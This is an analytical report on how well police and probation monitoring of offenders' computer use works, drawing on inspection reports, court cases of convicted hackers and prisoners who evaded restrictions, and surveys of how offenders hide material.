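Some of these companies serve schools as well as the police. Smoothwall's monitoring covers nearly 1.3 million students. Securus, whose software Surrey tested, sells one system to schools and another to police forces, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Success in schools is weak evidence that a program can withstand a determined adult, because a registered sex offender may be trying to avoid prison, whereas a pupil who gets around school software risks a detention.

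### What the evaluations established

In the Surrey pilot, the software searched offenders' PCs for particular words and phrases, and officers reviewed the results remotely. The evaluators had a separate category for captured violations that had no bearing on the person's risk, which were close to false alerts. They also hoped officers could use the software to notice and encourage healthy computer use, a benefit that a count of breaches would leave out.

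Six officers supervised the participants, so the trial cannot have been large, and Securus staff helped run it. It was also badly suited to measuring evasion. The software covered PCs, so the police could not see what a participant did on a phone. Nor could they have used its records to distinguish a participant who had learned to avoid the listed words from one who had stopped looking for children online.

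Seven years later the evidence had hardly improved. *The Role of Technology in Managing People Who Have Been Convicted* (2017), an article in *Child Abuse Review*, examined the tools then in use in England and Wales for people convicted of child abuse image offences. It concluded that nobody had proved whether any of them worked, and advised police and probation officers not to rely on them too much. The tools may still have worked, since a tool can work well for years without anyone testing it properly.

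For the thesis, Lilley then held long interviews with 47 police officers from 40 forces who used the software or might use it. Lilley concluded that remote monitoring has a range of potential benefits but also "significant drawbacks", and that forces lacked evidence about how and when to use it. The officers found the law ambiguous and needed guidance on almost every aspect of the software. Forces also needed to decide what they wanted the software to achieve and how to measure it.

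Only 17 forces used the software, so at least 23 of the 40 forces in the study did not. About half of the officers, or more, were therefore discussing a tool that their own force lacked. Their accounts help explain why forces hesitated to adopt it, but are less useful for learning how offenders behave once it is on their phones. Even officers who have used the software can describe only the evasion that somebody noticed, and case reports have the same limitation.

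In 2026 HMICFRS said that monitoring software deters offenders from looking for illegal images and alerts the police if they look anyway. In the same report, the inspectorate called for research and "meaningful field testing" of the technology that offender managers use, and said that police leads in this area had no identified funding for research. The number of forces using remote monitoring had by then roughly doubled since Lilley's study.

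Forces may have reasons to buy the software even if it misses most breaches. Smoothwall advertises eSafe's audit trail as protecting officers if an offender commits a serious crime, because it shows that they took active steps to manage that person. HMICFRS also found that some forces cannot measure the crime their offender managers prevent, and so put money into teams with more visible results, such as arrests. Managers can at least count the evidential statements that a monitoring company provides.

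### Officers without digital training

England and Wales had no national digital course for offender managers when HMICFRS wrote its report. Training within forces was often too limited to make officers confident with technology. In one force, offender managers with no digital training were examining devices by hand and asking one another what to do. The force could not be sure that they were doing this properly or noticing all signs of risk. It dealt with the problem after the inspectors pointed it out.

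A second force lacked equipment for reviewing phones and computers, and its offender managers were not confident that they could recognise evidence of a breach. The force employed some specialists in digital investigation, but they also supervised sex offenders themselves, so they could not give colleagues all the help they needed. Some teams were too far away to use the specialists.

Creedon had already asked the College of Policing, which sets national training, to review its digital training within twelve months. Three years later HMICFRS recommended a compulsory national course, with a deadline of April 2027. It also said that the national guidance for offender managers needed a section on online offenders, and that officers needed to know when and how to examine a device. Thames Valley Police had meanwhile written its own course, which the College was considering for national use.

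All this shows that many officers know too little about computers, but it does not show that skilled offenders exploit their ignorance. The inspectors did not compare offenders by skill, and an officer who does not know how to examine a phone may miss files that a novice made no attempt to hide.

Poor training could even make skill matter less. Suppose that trained officers detect most of the breaches by unskilled offenders and few of those by skilled ones, while untrained officers miss most breaches of both kinds:

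| Invented detection rates | Unskilled offenders | Skilled offenders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained officers | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Untrained officers | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

The untrained officers do worse with both groups, but skilled offenders have a smaller advantage over unskilled ones under their supervision. A researcher who looked only at the gap between the groups would think that the force with untrained officers had coped better with skilled offenders. Training would improve supervision overall and, on these numbers, widen the gap.

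### Caseloads and supervision on paper

Forces usually aim to give each offender manager about 50 people in the community, no more than a fifth of them high-risk. HMICFRS found that the better forces kept the number to 60 or below, and Cheshire expected to reach 43. Smoothwall says the usual number is 80 to 100. The company has an interest in overstating the workload because it sells a product to help with it, but some forces may well have caseloads that high.

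A rough calculation suggests that an officer with a caseload of 100 would not have time to visit everyone each quarter with a colleague. National guidance says that officers should visit in pairs, so if each visit takes three hours with travel, quarterly visits take 24 officer-hours per person a year. An officer who works 1,600 hours a year and has a caseload of 50 has 32 hours for each person, which leaves eight for risk assessments, paperwork and alerts. With a caseload of 100, the officer has only 16 hours for each person, eight fewer than the visits require. If the officer goes alone, the visits take 12 hours and leave four for other work.

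These hours are invented, and low-risk people need fewer visits, but HMICFRS saw forces save time in this way. In one force, single-officer visits had become the norm, and officers chose to make them without a supervisor's approval. Some forces also warned people before visiting, without a clear policy on when to do so. A warning gives the offender time to hide a second phone.

Some forces also placed people under court orders in what police call reactive management, where officers stop making regular visits and respond only if new information suggests a risk. National guidance reserves this for low-risk people with no order in force, because someone has to check that a person is obeying an order. Without visits, a person can keep an undisclosed device for years, even if they know little about computers.

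Supervisors had the same problem on a larger scale. In some forces one supervisor was responsible for 500 registered sex offenders, a number that HMICFRS called unmanageable. A supervisor would reach that number with ten officers who each managed the recommended 50 offenders. Some supervisors initialled records instead of reviewing them, and in one force many reviews were over a year late. An officer's mistake could therefore go uncorrected for several visits.

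Forensic work was slow too. Some forces took up to two years to examine a submitted device. Another force let investigators submit only one phone at a time and could take twelve months to accept the next, so police might not submit a suspect's third phone for two years. These delays mostly affect investigations of new offences, including those committed online by registered sex offenders.

The number of forces with overdue visits, risk assessments and plans fell from 14 in the 2021/22 inspections to ten in the 2023–25 inspections. The register has also grown more slowly than Creedon feared. He calculated that growth of 6% a year would bring it close to 80,000 by 2025, about 7,000 more than the actual figure.

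### A shortage of skill or of time?

The inspections point to both, with more evidence of a shortage of time. Many forces had overdue work, missed visits and overloaded supervisors, and the officers often knew what they should have been doing. Creedon reached a similar view after visiting seven forces. He rejected asking offender managers to work harder, because they were already at capacity and in many places overstretched. The published version of his review leaves out the supporting evidence as too sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how widespread the problem was.

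Part of the shortage comes from how officers spend their time. Creedon heard many accounts of officers setting out to catch people breaking rules, even when the breaches posed no real danger. He thought officers wasted time pursuing low-risk people for failing to report an online bank account while more dangerous people needed attention. Monitoring software could make this worse by constantly flagging minor breaches, but it could also help if forces used it to decide whom to visit first.

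The shortages of skill and time are hard to separate in practice. The force whose digital specialists had their own caseloads had some of the skill it needed, but the specialists didn't have time to share it. More time would have been less useful to the officers who examined phones without training, because they still wouldn't have known where to look. Training also takes officers away from their caseloads, which may be one reason overstretched forces put it off.

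Thames Valley's course offers a way to tell the two apart. If other forces adopted it in stages, without changing caseloads, researchers could compare how many breaches officers found before and after the training. A better test would be to plant material on phones and give the same phones to trained and untrained officers, because researchers would then know how much there was to find. They could hide some of the material crudely and some of it well to measure whether training helps more against unskilled or skilled concealment.

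Neither training nor time would be enough to deal with undisclosed devices. Officers in South Yorkshire have learned of such devices from what people revealed in polygraph tests.

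## Convicted hackers and skilled prisoners under computer restrictions

Several convicted hackers have broken computer restrictions, and one carried out some of the best-known hacks of 2022 while on bail. These cases are weaker evidence that technical skill defeats oversight than one might expect, because most of the breaches began with an ordinary device that anyone could have bought. Skill made more difference to the harm that followed. Prisoners can't buy devices in a shop, and skill seems to have mattered more to how they got around their restrictions. Nearly everyone in these cases got caught, so they may have been less careful than the skilled evaders nobody has found.

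### Arion Kurtaj's hotel room

Kurtaj belonged to Lapsus$, a loose international group that broke into companies and tried to extort money from them. Insurance Journal (2023) carried a detailed Bloomberg account of his trial. Police arrested him and another teenager in January 2022, and the next month the two took part in an attack on the chip maker Nvidia. The group stole about a terabyte of the company's software and published some of it.

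Police charged Kurtaj in April. His bail conditions banned him from using the internet, according to Computer Weekly, and police had confiscated his laptop, according to The Independent's *GTA 6 leaks hacked using hotel TV and Amazon Fire Stick*. After rival hackers published his personal details, police moved him to a Travelodge in Bicester for his safety. They therefore knew where he was living, but the reports of the case do not describe anyone searching the room or monitoring a device in it.

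In September 2022 he broke into Uber, the finance company Revolut and Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series. He got into Rockstar's systems on 16 September and downloaded videos, design documents and source code for an unreleased game the next day. Rockstar had shut him out and reported the theft to the FBI by 19 September, and British police raided the hotel room on the 22nd. He had attacked Uber and Revolut only days before Rockstar, so he was online for at least a week and could have been breaching the ban since April.

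Uber put its loss at about $2.8 million. A lawyer for Rockstar's parent company told the court it had spent more than $1.5 million on legal and communications firms and more than $2 million on other outside help. Computing's *Teenage Lapsus$ hacker sentenced to indefinite hospital confinement* gives Rockstar's own figure as $5 million. Kurtaj also tried to reach 74,000 Revolut customer records.

Kurtaj made little effort to hide the attacks. He sent taunting messages to Uber's staff, and posted the stolen Rockstar material on a fan forum under a name that referred to the Uber hack. He then used Rockstar's internal messaging system to threaten to release the source code. Police traced a Telegram account to the hotel and found him there. Detectives discovered the breach of bail because they were investigating crimes his victims had reported. If he had used the hotel internet only to watch films,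 he might have broken his bail every day without anyone finding out.

Press reports dwelt on how he got online. Martin's *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay* reports that the court heard he had used an Amazon Fire Stick, a cheap device for streaming television, plugged into the hotel TV. The Bloomberg account gives more weight to an iPhone that officers found partly under the bed covers, because Rockstar's logs showed a device of the same type and specification. He may well have used both. Anyone can buy either device in a shop, and an officer could have found either without forensic training.

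The phone also shows how much an ordinary product now lets its owner conceal, even if the owner is a novice. Kurtaj refused to hand over the PIN, and the police had still not got into the phone by the end of the trial. According to City of London Police, one of the charges against him was for failing to comply with a section 49 notice, a legal demand for access to protected data.

Even the attacks needed less technical ability than their results suggest. Prosecutors said the group got into Rockstar by posing as a worker who had lost or forgotten a password. Martin notes that Lapsus$ relied heavily on deceiving people and needed little or no ability to exploit technical flaws. Still, few 17-year-olds could have done what Kurtaj did. He was good at getting company staff to let him in. That skill might also have helped him with a probation officer, although there is no sign that he needed it.

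Psychiatrists found Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit to stand trial. A jury decided that he had committed the acts in all twelve charges, and in December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. City of London Police said he had continued "undeterred" after they had arrested him and seized his devices, and a court had released him on bail. A doctor responsible for his care told the trial that hacking gave him "street cred". Supervision that relies on fear of getting caught will do little to stop someone who wants people to know what he has done.

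### An attack on the police and a later case

Kurtaj's co-defendant, whom the court did not name because of his age, admitted an offence relating to the hacking of City of London Police's cloud storage weeks after his arrest in 2022, The Independent reports. The force was investigating him at the time. Unlike the RemoteCOM leak, which exposed an overseer's records to an outsider, this attack involved a suspect and targeted his investigators. A suspect who can read investigators' files may learn what the police know and what they have missed, an option that an unskilled suspect would rarely have. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the intrusion helped him avoid detection. He received a youth order that included 18 months of supervision and, according to Martin, limits on his internet use.

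In another British case, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair hacked Transport for London in 2024. The attack disabled more than 140 systems and cost £29 million to fix, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*. Both hackers were already known to the police. In October 2023, shortly after he turned 16, Flowers received a cease and desist order for minor cybercrime, according to The Chiswick Calendar's *Teenagers who hacked TfL causing millions of pounds of damage jailed*.

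After the attack, Flowers got bail with strict conditions and broke them in March and May 2025, according to the National Crime Agency. The breaches could have ranged from a forbidden phone call to preparations for another attack.

US prosecutors allege that Jubair and others carried out 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). British police had first arrested him in February 2021. If the allegation is true, that arrest did not stop him. But an arrest is much weaker than continuous supervision, and the charges do not show that he defeated any particular computer restriction.

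### Conor Fitzpatrick's new iPhone

Fitzpatrick faced much more detailed restrictions than Kurtaj. He had founded BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen personal data that eventually held more than 14 billion records. In July 2023 he pleaded guilty to two charges over the stolen data and one of possessing child abuse images, and the court released him on bail until sentencing.

*Order Setting Conditions of Release* (2023), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, barred the defendant from using any computer or the internet unless a pretrial officer had installed monitoring software. The software could record his keystrokes, chats and email. He had to pay for it and could not remove, tamper with or reverse engineer it. He needed the probation office's approval to visit websites about programming, computer networking or security research. The order also banned virtual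 private networks (VPNs), which can hide where a user is connecting from.

The judge had evidently prepared for an expert who might attack the monitoring software, but Fitzpatrick got a new iPhone instead. Niemeyer (2025) recounts in *United States of America v. Conor Brian Fitzpatrick*, an opinion of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Fitzpatrick began breaking the conditions immediately after the plea hearing and continued for about three months. He used the phone and a VPN almost every day to join chatrooms on Discord, a messaging service, without his probation officer's knowledge.

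Robert Ellis, whose breaches took no technical skill, had also used unapproved devices. Fitzpatrick's VPN was an extra precaution, but it probably did little to hide him from his officer, who had no monitoring software on the phone. VPNs are consumer products that many people with no technical training use.

Three months of almost daily use also suggests that the officer had very little chance of noticing. If each day had carried an independent 3% chance of discovery, Fitzpatrick would have had only about a 6% chance of going 90 days undetected. His risk on most days was more likely close to zero because nobody was watching the phone, though he may have been lucky.

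The opinion reports that the breaches were discovered but does not explain how. Three months from the plea hearing ends in mid-October, but officers did not arrest him again until 2 January 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Jailed BreachForums creator, admin sentenced to 20 years of supervised release*. He may have stopped in October, or investigators may have needed time to collect evidence. Either way, almost six months passed between the first breach and the arrest.

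The recorded harm was slight. Fitzpatrick, who had run the largest English-language forum of its kind, mostly talked online while evading his restrictions. He told friends that he was innocent of the crimes he had just admitted, and joked about selling government secrets to China or Russia. People in the chatrooms discussed hacking various targets, but the appeals court did not attribute any new hack or sale of data to him during those months.

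### A second sentence for Fitzpatrick

In January 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema sentenced Fitzpatrick to the 17 days he had already spent in custody, followed by 20 years of supervised release. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended 188 to 235 months in prison. Brinkema thought prison would be dangerous for a young autistic man and that supervised release gave the best chance of protecting the community. She expected his parents to help supervise him at home.

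The Fourth Circuit overturned the sentence a year later. Niemeyer noted that Fitzpatrick had broken his bail conditions while living under his parents' supervision, and had committed his original crimes in the same house. The parents were part of the oversight, but nothing in the ruling indicates that they knew about the phone. A parent could notice an unfamiliar iPhone without understanding VPNs, but a son who spends most of his time alone in his room can hide one.

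Niemeyer objected that Brinkema had relied almost entirely on Fitzpatrick's autism and youth. She had not explained why supervised release would be enough after his repeated breaches, or how 17 days would deter anyone else. The ruling did not hold that supervision could never work for a skilled hacker.

Brinkema resentenced him on 16 September 2025 to 36 months in prison, with credit for time served. *Conor Brian Fitzpatrick Re-Sentenced* (Dissent, 2025) reports that she kept the 20 years of supervised release and its conditions, so the court still relies on probation officers to control his computer use, probably into the 2040s.

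There is some evidence that he complied between the two sentences. He was confined to his home and had no internet access for the first year. According to The Record's *BreachForums administrator given three-year prison stint after resentencing*, his lawyers gave the court letters in which his parents and doctors said he had followed every rule for 20 months and had not used an electronic device. His parents and doctors had an interest in saying so. But prosecutors wanted 15 years, so they had good reason to bring up any new breach they knew of, and the arguments The Record quotes mention only the breaches before his first sentence.

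If the letters are accurate, Fitzpatrick broke his conditions almost every day in 2023 and then stopped, though his computer skills hadn't changed. By then he had spent 17 days in jail and was under home confinement. For most of the 20 months, he also knew that another court might send him to prison or had reason to expect that it would. Skill doesn't determine whether a person will try to evade restrictions, though it may determine what evasion they could manage.

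### Tommy DeVoss forgets the mouse

DeVoss began hacking military, bank and company websites in his early teens. In 2000 a court put him on juvenile probation and barred him from computers and other electronic devices, including games consoles, until he was 21. He says in Pulse Uganda's *How convicts ordered to stay offline try to slip their digital leashes* that he used computers anyway, but did nothing illegal with them beyond having them.

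One morning DeVoss's probation officer arrived unannounced. DeVoss took his computer apart and hid the pieces under the mattress, but he forgot to hide the mouse, and he was sent to prison. His skill may have helped him dismantle the machine quickly, although anyone with a laptop could have hidden it there whole. The officer could tell from the mouse that something was wrong, without needing to find or examine the computer.

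The total ban made the visit more effective, because the mouse would not have suggested a violation if DeVoss had been allowed one monitored computer. But the ban also kept him from using his skill lawfully. He says the authorities refused to relax it to let him go to college. He worked as a line cook and was not even allowed to clock himself in. The ban had expired by the time he left prison for the last time, and he later made a living finding security flaws for companies that pay for such reports.

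DeVoss was describing events from years earlier, and he is the only source for most of the story. He does not say how long he had been using the computer before the visit. A surprise visit can find an unauthorised computer only if the computer is there at the time, so a person who keeps it elsewhere may pass many such visits.

### Did Kevin Mitnick comply?

Mitnick, once the most famous hacker in the United States, may be an example of a highly skilled person who obeyed his restrictions. He left federal prison in January 2000 and began three years of supervised release, during which he needed his probation officer's approval to use computers, mobile phones or anything else that could connect to the internet. A federal appeals court had upheld those restrictions in 1998. No court revoked his supervised release, and it ended on schedule in January 2003.

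Mitnick's earlier record is much worse. In 1989 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison and three years of supervised release for breaking into a computer company's network. Towards the end of that supervision he hacked into a telephone company's voicemail. He fled when the authorities came after him in 1992, and the FBI caught him in North Carolina in February 1995. A judge later gave him 14 months for breaking the terms of his release.

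Mitnick was no less skilled by 2000, but he was 36, had spent almost five years in custody, and could now make money lawfully from his reputation. He published a book about how hackers deceive people while still under supervision. The conditions also let him ask for exceptions, so he could seek more freedom without breaking a rule.

Mitnick's fame may also have helped the probation office. A stranger who saw him at a public computer would have known he was not supposed to be there, and might have called a reporter. Very few supervised people attract that kind of attention.

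There is no evidence that Mitnick broke the rules in those three years, and there are good reasons why he might have followed them. His clean record doesn't prove that he complied, though, since a man who had avoided the FBI for more than two years could presumably have hidden a phone from a probation officer.

### Hidden computers in an Ohio prison

The prisoners at Marion Correctional Institution in Ohio needed more skill than any of the people on bail or probation. The state's Inspector General reported in 2017 that they had built two computers and connected them to the prison network. They carried the parts about 1,100 feet through the prison, past its security checks, and hid the computers on plywood boards in the ceiling above a training-room closet.

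The prisoners used the computers to make passes to restricted parts of the prison and to look up other prisoners' records. One prisoner took another's personal details and applied for bank cards in his name. The computers also held hacking software.

The parts came from a programme in which prisoners dismantled old computers for recycling, so the prison was relying on their technical labour in at least one sense. The prison gave them parts and practice at handling them, but supervised the work too loosely to notice what went missing. Relying on prisoners' labour is different from relying on them for knowledge that the staff lacked, since an officer could have counted hard drives without knowing how to install one.

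Relying on prisoners' knowledge would be harder to correct. If a prisoner sets up a network that no staff member understands, staff can inspect it only by asking him or hiring someone else. The prison can avoid this by keeping prisoners away from such work, but it then has to pay for the work and loses a useful form of training.

Staff discovered the computers in July 2015, after the corrections department's recently installed internet filter automatically flagged a user for exceeding the daily limit. The login belonged to a contractor who was not working at the time. Staff traced the connection to a network switch, then followed a cable up into the ceiling. It is less clear how long the computers had been running.

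The filter flagged excessive traffic, and the login was suspicious because it was used when the contractor was not at work. The filter did not have to recognise a hidden computer or work out what the prisoners were doing. The prisoners had built and concealed the machines well, but staff could check their pattern of use against a timetable. The prisoners might have avoided detection for longer if they had used the connection less, or only while the contractor was at work.

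Staff then mishandled the discovery by removing the machines before state investigators could examine them in place and by being slow to tell the police. The Inspector General largely criticized basic supervision, and better training in computer forensics would not have fixed most of the failures.

### The flaw in Idaho's prison tablets

In July 2018 the Idaho Department of Correction announced that 364 prisoners had exploited a flaw in their tablets to add nearly $225,000 in credit to their own accounts, an average of about $620 each. The tablets came from JPay, a company that sells email, music and games to prisoners. Fifty of the prisoners added more than $1,000 each, and the largest sum was just under $10,000.

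This breach happened entirely on approved devices, so a search for hidden phones would have missed it. The department's investigators found the false credits, and JPay had recovered about $65,000 of them by the time of the announcement. The company also blocked the prisoners from downloading music and games until they paid back the rest. The announcement did not establish how long the prisoners had been using the flaw.

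The department said that every prisoner involved had acted deliberately, and that the method required knowledge of the system and several steps. By far the most likely explanation is that one or a few of the 364 prisoners found the flaw and told others, since hundreds of people in several institutions are unlikely to have found it separately. The department did not publicly name a discoverer or trace how the method spread.

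Skill can matter a great deal in a case like this even if most of the prisoners have very little. Suppose each of 3,000 prisoners with a tablet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. Once that person shares the method, the others need only copy it. The company has to secure the tablet against its most capable user, and testing it on an average prisoner would make it look far safer than it is.

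Sharing a method also raises the risk of getting caught. If a single prisoner had added $5 a month to an account, the credits might have looked like an accounting error. But 364 people added nearly $225,000, which left many more false entries to notice and many more people who might talk. The ledger probably also made detection easier, because it recorded each false credit under somebody's name. Monitoring software keeps no such record of breaches, so a shared method of evading it might spread for longer before anyone notices.

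### Skill that hides a breach and skill that makes it worse

The five cases with a reasonably clear breach differ in where skill came in:

| Case | How the breach began | Skill needed to evade | Recorded harm | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtaj | A phone and a streaming device | Little | Millions of dollars in costs | Victims' reports and police tracing |
| Fitzpatrick | A new phone and a VPN | Little | Forbidden chats, no known new hack | Unclear |
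| DeVoss | An undisclosed computer | Little | None, by his own account | An unannounced visit |
| Marion | Computers built from scrap | Considerable | False passes and identity fraud | A warning about network traffic |
| Idaho | A flaw in approved tablets | Some to find it, less to copy it | Nearly $225,000 in false credits | An investigation of the credits |

Skill probably matters more to evasion when easier methods are unavailable. Kurtaj, Fitzpatrick and DeVoss were all living outside prison, where getting another device is easier than defeating monitoring software, and none of them seems to have used much of his skill to hide. The Marion prisoners had to build their own computers, and somebody in Idaho had to find a flaw in the device that the prison allowed. Prisoners sometimes get smuggled phones, so the contrast between prison and outside isn't absolute.

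If probation officers became very good at finding undisclosed devices, unskilled people would have few ways left to evade supervision, but skilled people could still try to defeat the software on their approved laptops. Total evasion would fall, and skilled people would account for a larger share of it. An officer might then wrongly conclude that supervision had become less effective against skilled people, when their share had grown only because unskilled people were evading less.

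Skill that raises the harm from a breach is a separate problem, and can exist even if the skilled person is no harder to catch. As a rough guide,

expected harm = chance of a breach × days before discovery × harm per day

In an invented example, a novice and a hacker each have a 10% chance of using a hidden phone, and an officer would find either phone after 30 days. The novice would cause £100 of harm a day and the hacker £100,000. The expected harm is therefore £300 for the novice and £300,000 for the hacker, although the officer detects both equally well. If nothing else changed, the officer would have to find the hacker's phone within about 43 minutes to reduce the expected harm to £300.

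Judge Patricia Lees had this kind of risk in mind when she sent Kurtaj to hospital. She said he remained a high risk to the public "through skill in gaining unfettered access to computers", as quoted in The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023). She would have worried much less about his ability to hide a phone from the police if he had wanted the phone only to watch films.

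Serious harm can also speed up discovery. Police reached Kurtaj six days after he entered Rockstar's systems, whereas Fitzpatrick's quieter breaches went on for about three months. Companies employ people to look for intruders and report the ones they find, but nobody had a similar reason to report Fitzpatrick's conversations. Detection that relies on victims' complaints comes too late to prevent the first loss, and it works badly when victims can't complain or don't know they are victims.

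The distinction does not always hold, since a hacker who gets into police files, as Kurtaj's co-defendant did, might use the same ability to cause harm and to avoid detection. Hidden phones may also appear so often in these stories partly because they are easier to find than a well-hidden change to a program. An unannounced visit to a hacker's room is still a sensible first step for officers, since recognising a phone under the bedclothes takes no expertise.

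## What offenders with more and less technical skill do to hide

Convicted hackers are not typical of the people whose computers the police monitor. Several research teams have studied how much people convicted of online sexual offences against children know about computers and what they did to hide. On average, they seem to know about as much as anyone else. Many hid something, usually by simple means, and some had used stronger methods for other purposes but not for the offence. No study seems to have directly tested whether people with more skill hide more.

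Nearly all of this research is about how offenders hide an offence from relatives or a possible investigation before any arrest, rather than how they evade supervision already in place.

### How much convicted offenders know about computers

The most detailed survey is an American one, *Technical Behaviours of Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offenders* (Steel, Newman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote to 2,508 people on two sex offender registries who had been convicted of offences involving child abuse images in the previous ten years. Only 78, about 3%, completed the anonymous questionnaire. The researchers compared their answers with those of 254 members of the public, matched on gender.

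*Technical profiles of child sexual exploitation material offenders* (Steel, Newman and colleagues, 2023) apparently compared the technical ability of the same two groups, using participants' self-ratings, occupation, education and devices owned. The groups did not differ significantly in ability, and the convicted group was less keen on new technology. However, a sample of 78 could easily miss a modest difference, and education is a loose measure of computer skill because degrees in subjects such as history don't teach skills like encryption.

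Earlier studies make offenders look more skilled. *An integrative review of historical technology and countermeasure usage trends* (Steel, Newman and colleagues, 2020) reviews 33 papers. In one, from New Zealand, 32% of offenders rated their own computer skill as high and 30% as medium, but the study had no comparison group. In another, by Wolak and colleagues, 54% of offenders arrested in the US in about 2001 were rated "very" or "extremely" knowledgeable about the internet. That rating probably required less knowledge in 2001 than it would now.

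Sentencing records are less useful for measuring skill. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) examined 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for offences such as possessing or sharing abuse images, rather than making them. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the offender used a computer, but this increase applied in more than 95% of the cases and doesn't distinguish skilled users from unskilled ones.

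### How many people hid something

Estimates of the share of offenders who hid something range from 8% to 88%. Most of the figures come from Steel and colleagues' 2020 review, and the last comes from their own survey.

| Group | Measure of skill | Share who hid something | What counted as hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US arrests, about 2001 | Rated knowledge of the internet | 20% | "Sophisticated" methods only |
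| Australian cases, 2005–2011 | None given | 46% | Any method, including deleting files |
| Police files (Seto and colleagues, 2010) | None given | 80% | Technical and other methods, including simple deletion |
| Clinical patients in the same study | None given | 8% | The same |
| US anonymous survey, 2022 | Self-rating, occupation, education and devices | 88% | A long list, including clearing the browser history |

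Much of the range comes from differences in what counts as hiding. In the 2022 survey, 68% of respondents had cleared their browser history in connection with the offence, which many people do for innocent reasons. The researchers also counted using file-sharing programs, which 63% reported, though people use these mainly to get files. Only 18% had encrypted individual files to protect the illegal material.

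The convicted group used more of the listed methods in their lives generally, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.2 for the public. Most of the difference came from simple steps such as clearing browser history, which 86% had done at some time, compared with 49% of the public. Their use of encryption was not significantly higher.

But differing definitions cannot explain why the figure was 80% in police files and 8% among patients, because both figures come from one study that used the same definition. The police may have examined devices, while clinicians may have relied on what patients chose to mention. If so, the patients may have hidden as much as the offenders in the police files but not told their clinicians.

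Many police forces stop examining devices once they have enough evidence to prosecute, according to Steel and colleagues' 2020 review. An offender who left some images in plain view and hid the rest well could therefore appear in police records as having hidden nothing. This may be one reason encryption was more common in the anonymous survey than in the studies based on arrests and case files, which put it between 3% and 8%.

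In *Internet Child Sex Offenders' Concerns about Online Security*, Balfe, Gallagher and colleagues (2014) reviewed research published between 2000 and 2011. They found that a "surprisingly large number" of apprehended offenders did not seem to use any technology to disguise their identity online, and that awareness of risk varied widely. They called for a major research programme on the subject.

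### Skills that people had but did not use

The 2022 survey asked people which methods they used in general and which they used for the offence. The difference gives a rough measure of unused skill. Of the 78 respondents, 24 had encrypted individual files and 14 had done so for the illegal material, so at least 10 had used the method but not for that material. Similarly, 14 had encrypted a whole computer and 6 had done so for the offence, so at least 8 had used that method but not for the offence.

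Some of these people may have learned to encrypt only after their arrest. Steel and colleagues suggest that getting caught could explain why the group used so many precautions in general. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since nine people said they had downloaded a guide to hiding their activities for the offence, but only three said they had ever downloaded one.

The US arrest study also suggests that most highly knowledgeable offenders did not use sophisticated means to hide things. If 54 of every 100 people arrested were highly knowledgeable and only 20 of the 100 used such means, then at least 34 of the 54, or 63%, did not.

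We can't tell from these totals whether hiding rose with skill. If all 20 sophisticated hiders belonged to the knowledgeable group, 37% of that group used sophisticated methods and nobody else did. If they were spread across both groups in proportion to group size, the rate was 20% in each. Some link is likely, but partly by definition, because sophisticated methods take some knowledge to use.

The researchers could test the link by comparing skill and concealment within their 78 respondents, but the sample is probably too small to settle much. If 10 of the 39 more skilled people had encrypted files for the offence, compared with 4 of the 39 less skilled, the difference would be large in practice but would not reach the team's 1% threshold for statistical significance. In 2022 the researchers left it to future research to find out whether the people who used advanced methods had anything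 in common.

Offenders' efforts to hide material may depend on how much they have, as well as on their skill. Lukas analyzed US arrests and found that people who used encryption tended to have larger collections. They may have had more reason to worry, but according to the 2020 review, the pattern could instead reflect changes in technology over the period.

Using a skill once is also much easier than using it every time. Someone who takes full precautions on 99 occasions out of 100 has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 occasions without a lapse (0.99^200). A single lapse can leave a file on a disk for years. DeVoss made this kind of mistake when he hid his computer but forgot the mouse.

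### Why people who could hide did not

The best-documented reason offenders don't hide files is that hiding them is inconvenient. When the 2022 survey by Steel and colleagues asked people why they had stored images where they did, 45% mentioned convenience or easy access, and 19% mentioned hiding or encrypting them. Another 14% had used the default location or made no particular choice. One respondent said he kept files because he "didn't want to look for it in the internet again".

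Better protection also used to be less practical. According to the 2020 review, the best-known anonymity network was at first too slow for sustained downloading of images. Its capacity grew about fivefold over the following years, and more offenders began to use it. People who avoided it early on may have known that it was safer.

Habit also seems to strongly influence which technology offenders use. In the survey, 87% kept using the technology through which they had first found abuse images, and just over half used their favourite technology more than 90% of the time. The 2020 review similarly found that offenders often stayed with familiar technology after better options appeared. An offender who later learned a safer method would have had to change an established routine to benefit from it.

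The evidence on impulse is less direct. Steene, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review into Risk and Protective Factors for Online Sex Offending*, identified difficulty with impulses and preoccupation with sex as risk factors across 43 studies. In one British study in the review, 505 internet offenders scored higher on acting without thinking than 526 people who had abused children in person. This fits McDaniel's view that sex offenders struggle with impulse control. But an impulsive person may have set up good precautions when calmer, and the review does not report whether the more impulsive offenders hid less.

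One respondent to the 2022 survey described a cycle in which he hoarded images, then became depressed and destroyed them. An investigator would have found everything during the hoarding but might have found very little a week later, even though the respondent's skill had not changed.

Many offenders may also have thought they were already safe. In the survey, 82% said anonymity was at least moderately important in choosing a technology, and 67% said the same about a lack of police. Yet the technology they used most was file sharing, where police tools could follow trading in almost real time. They seem to have cared about avoiding detection but misjudged where it was likely. The sample probably overstates how common this mistake was, because police concentrated on file-sharing networks and so caught more of the people who used them.

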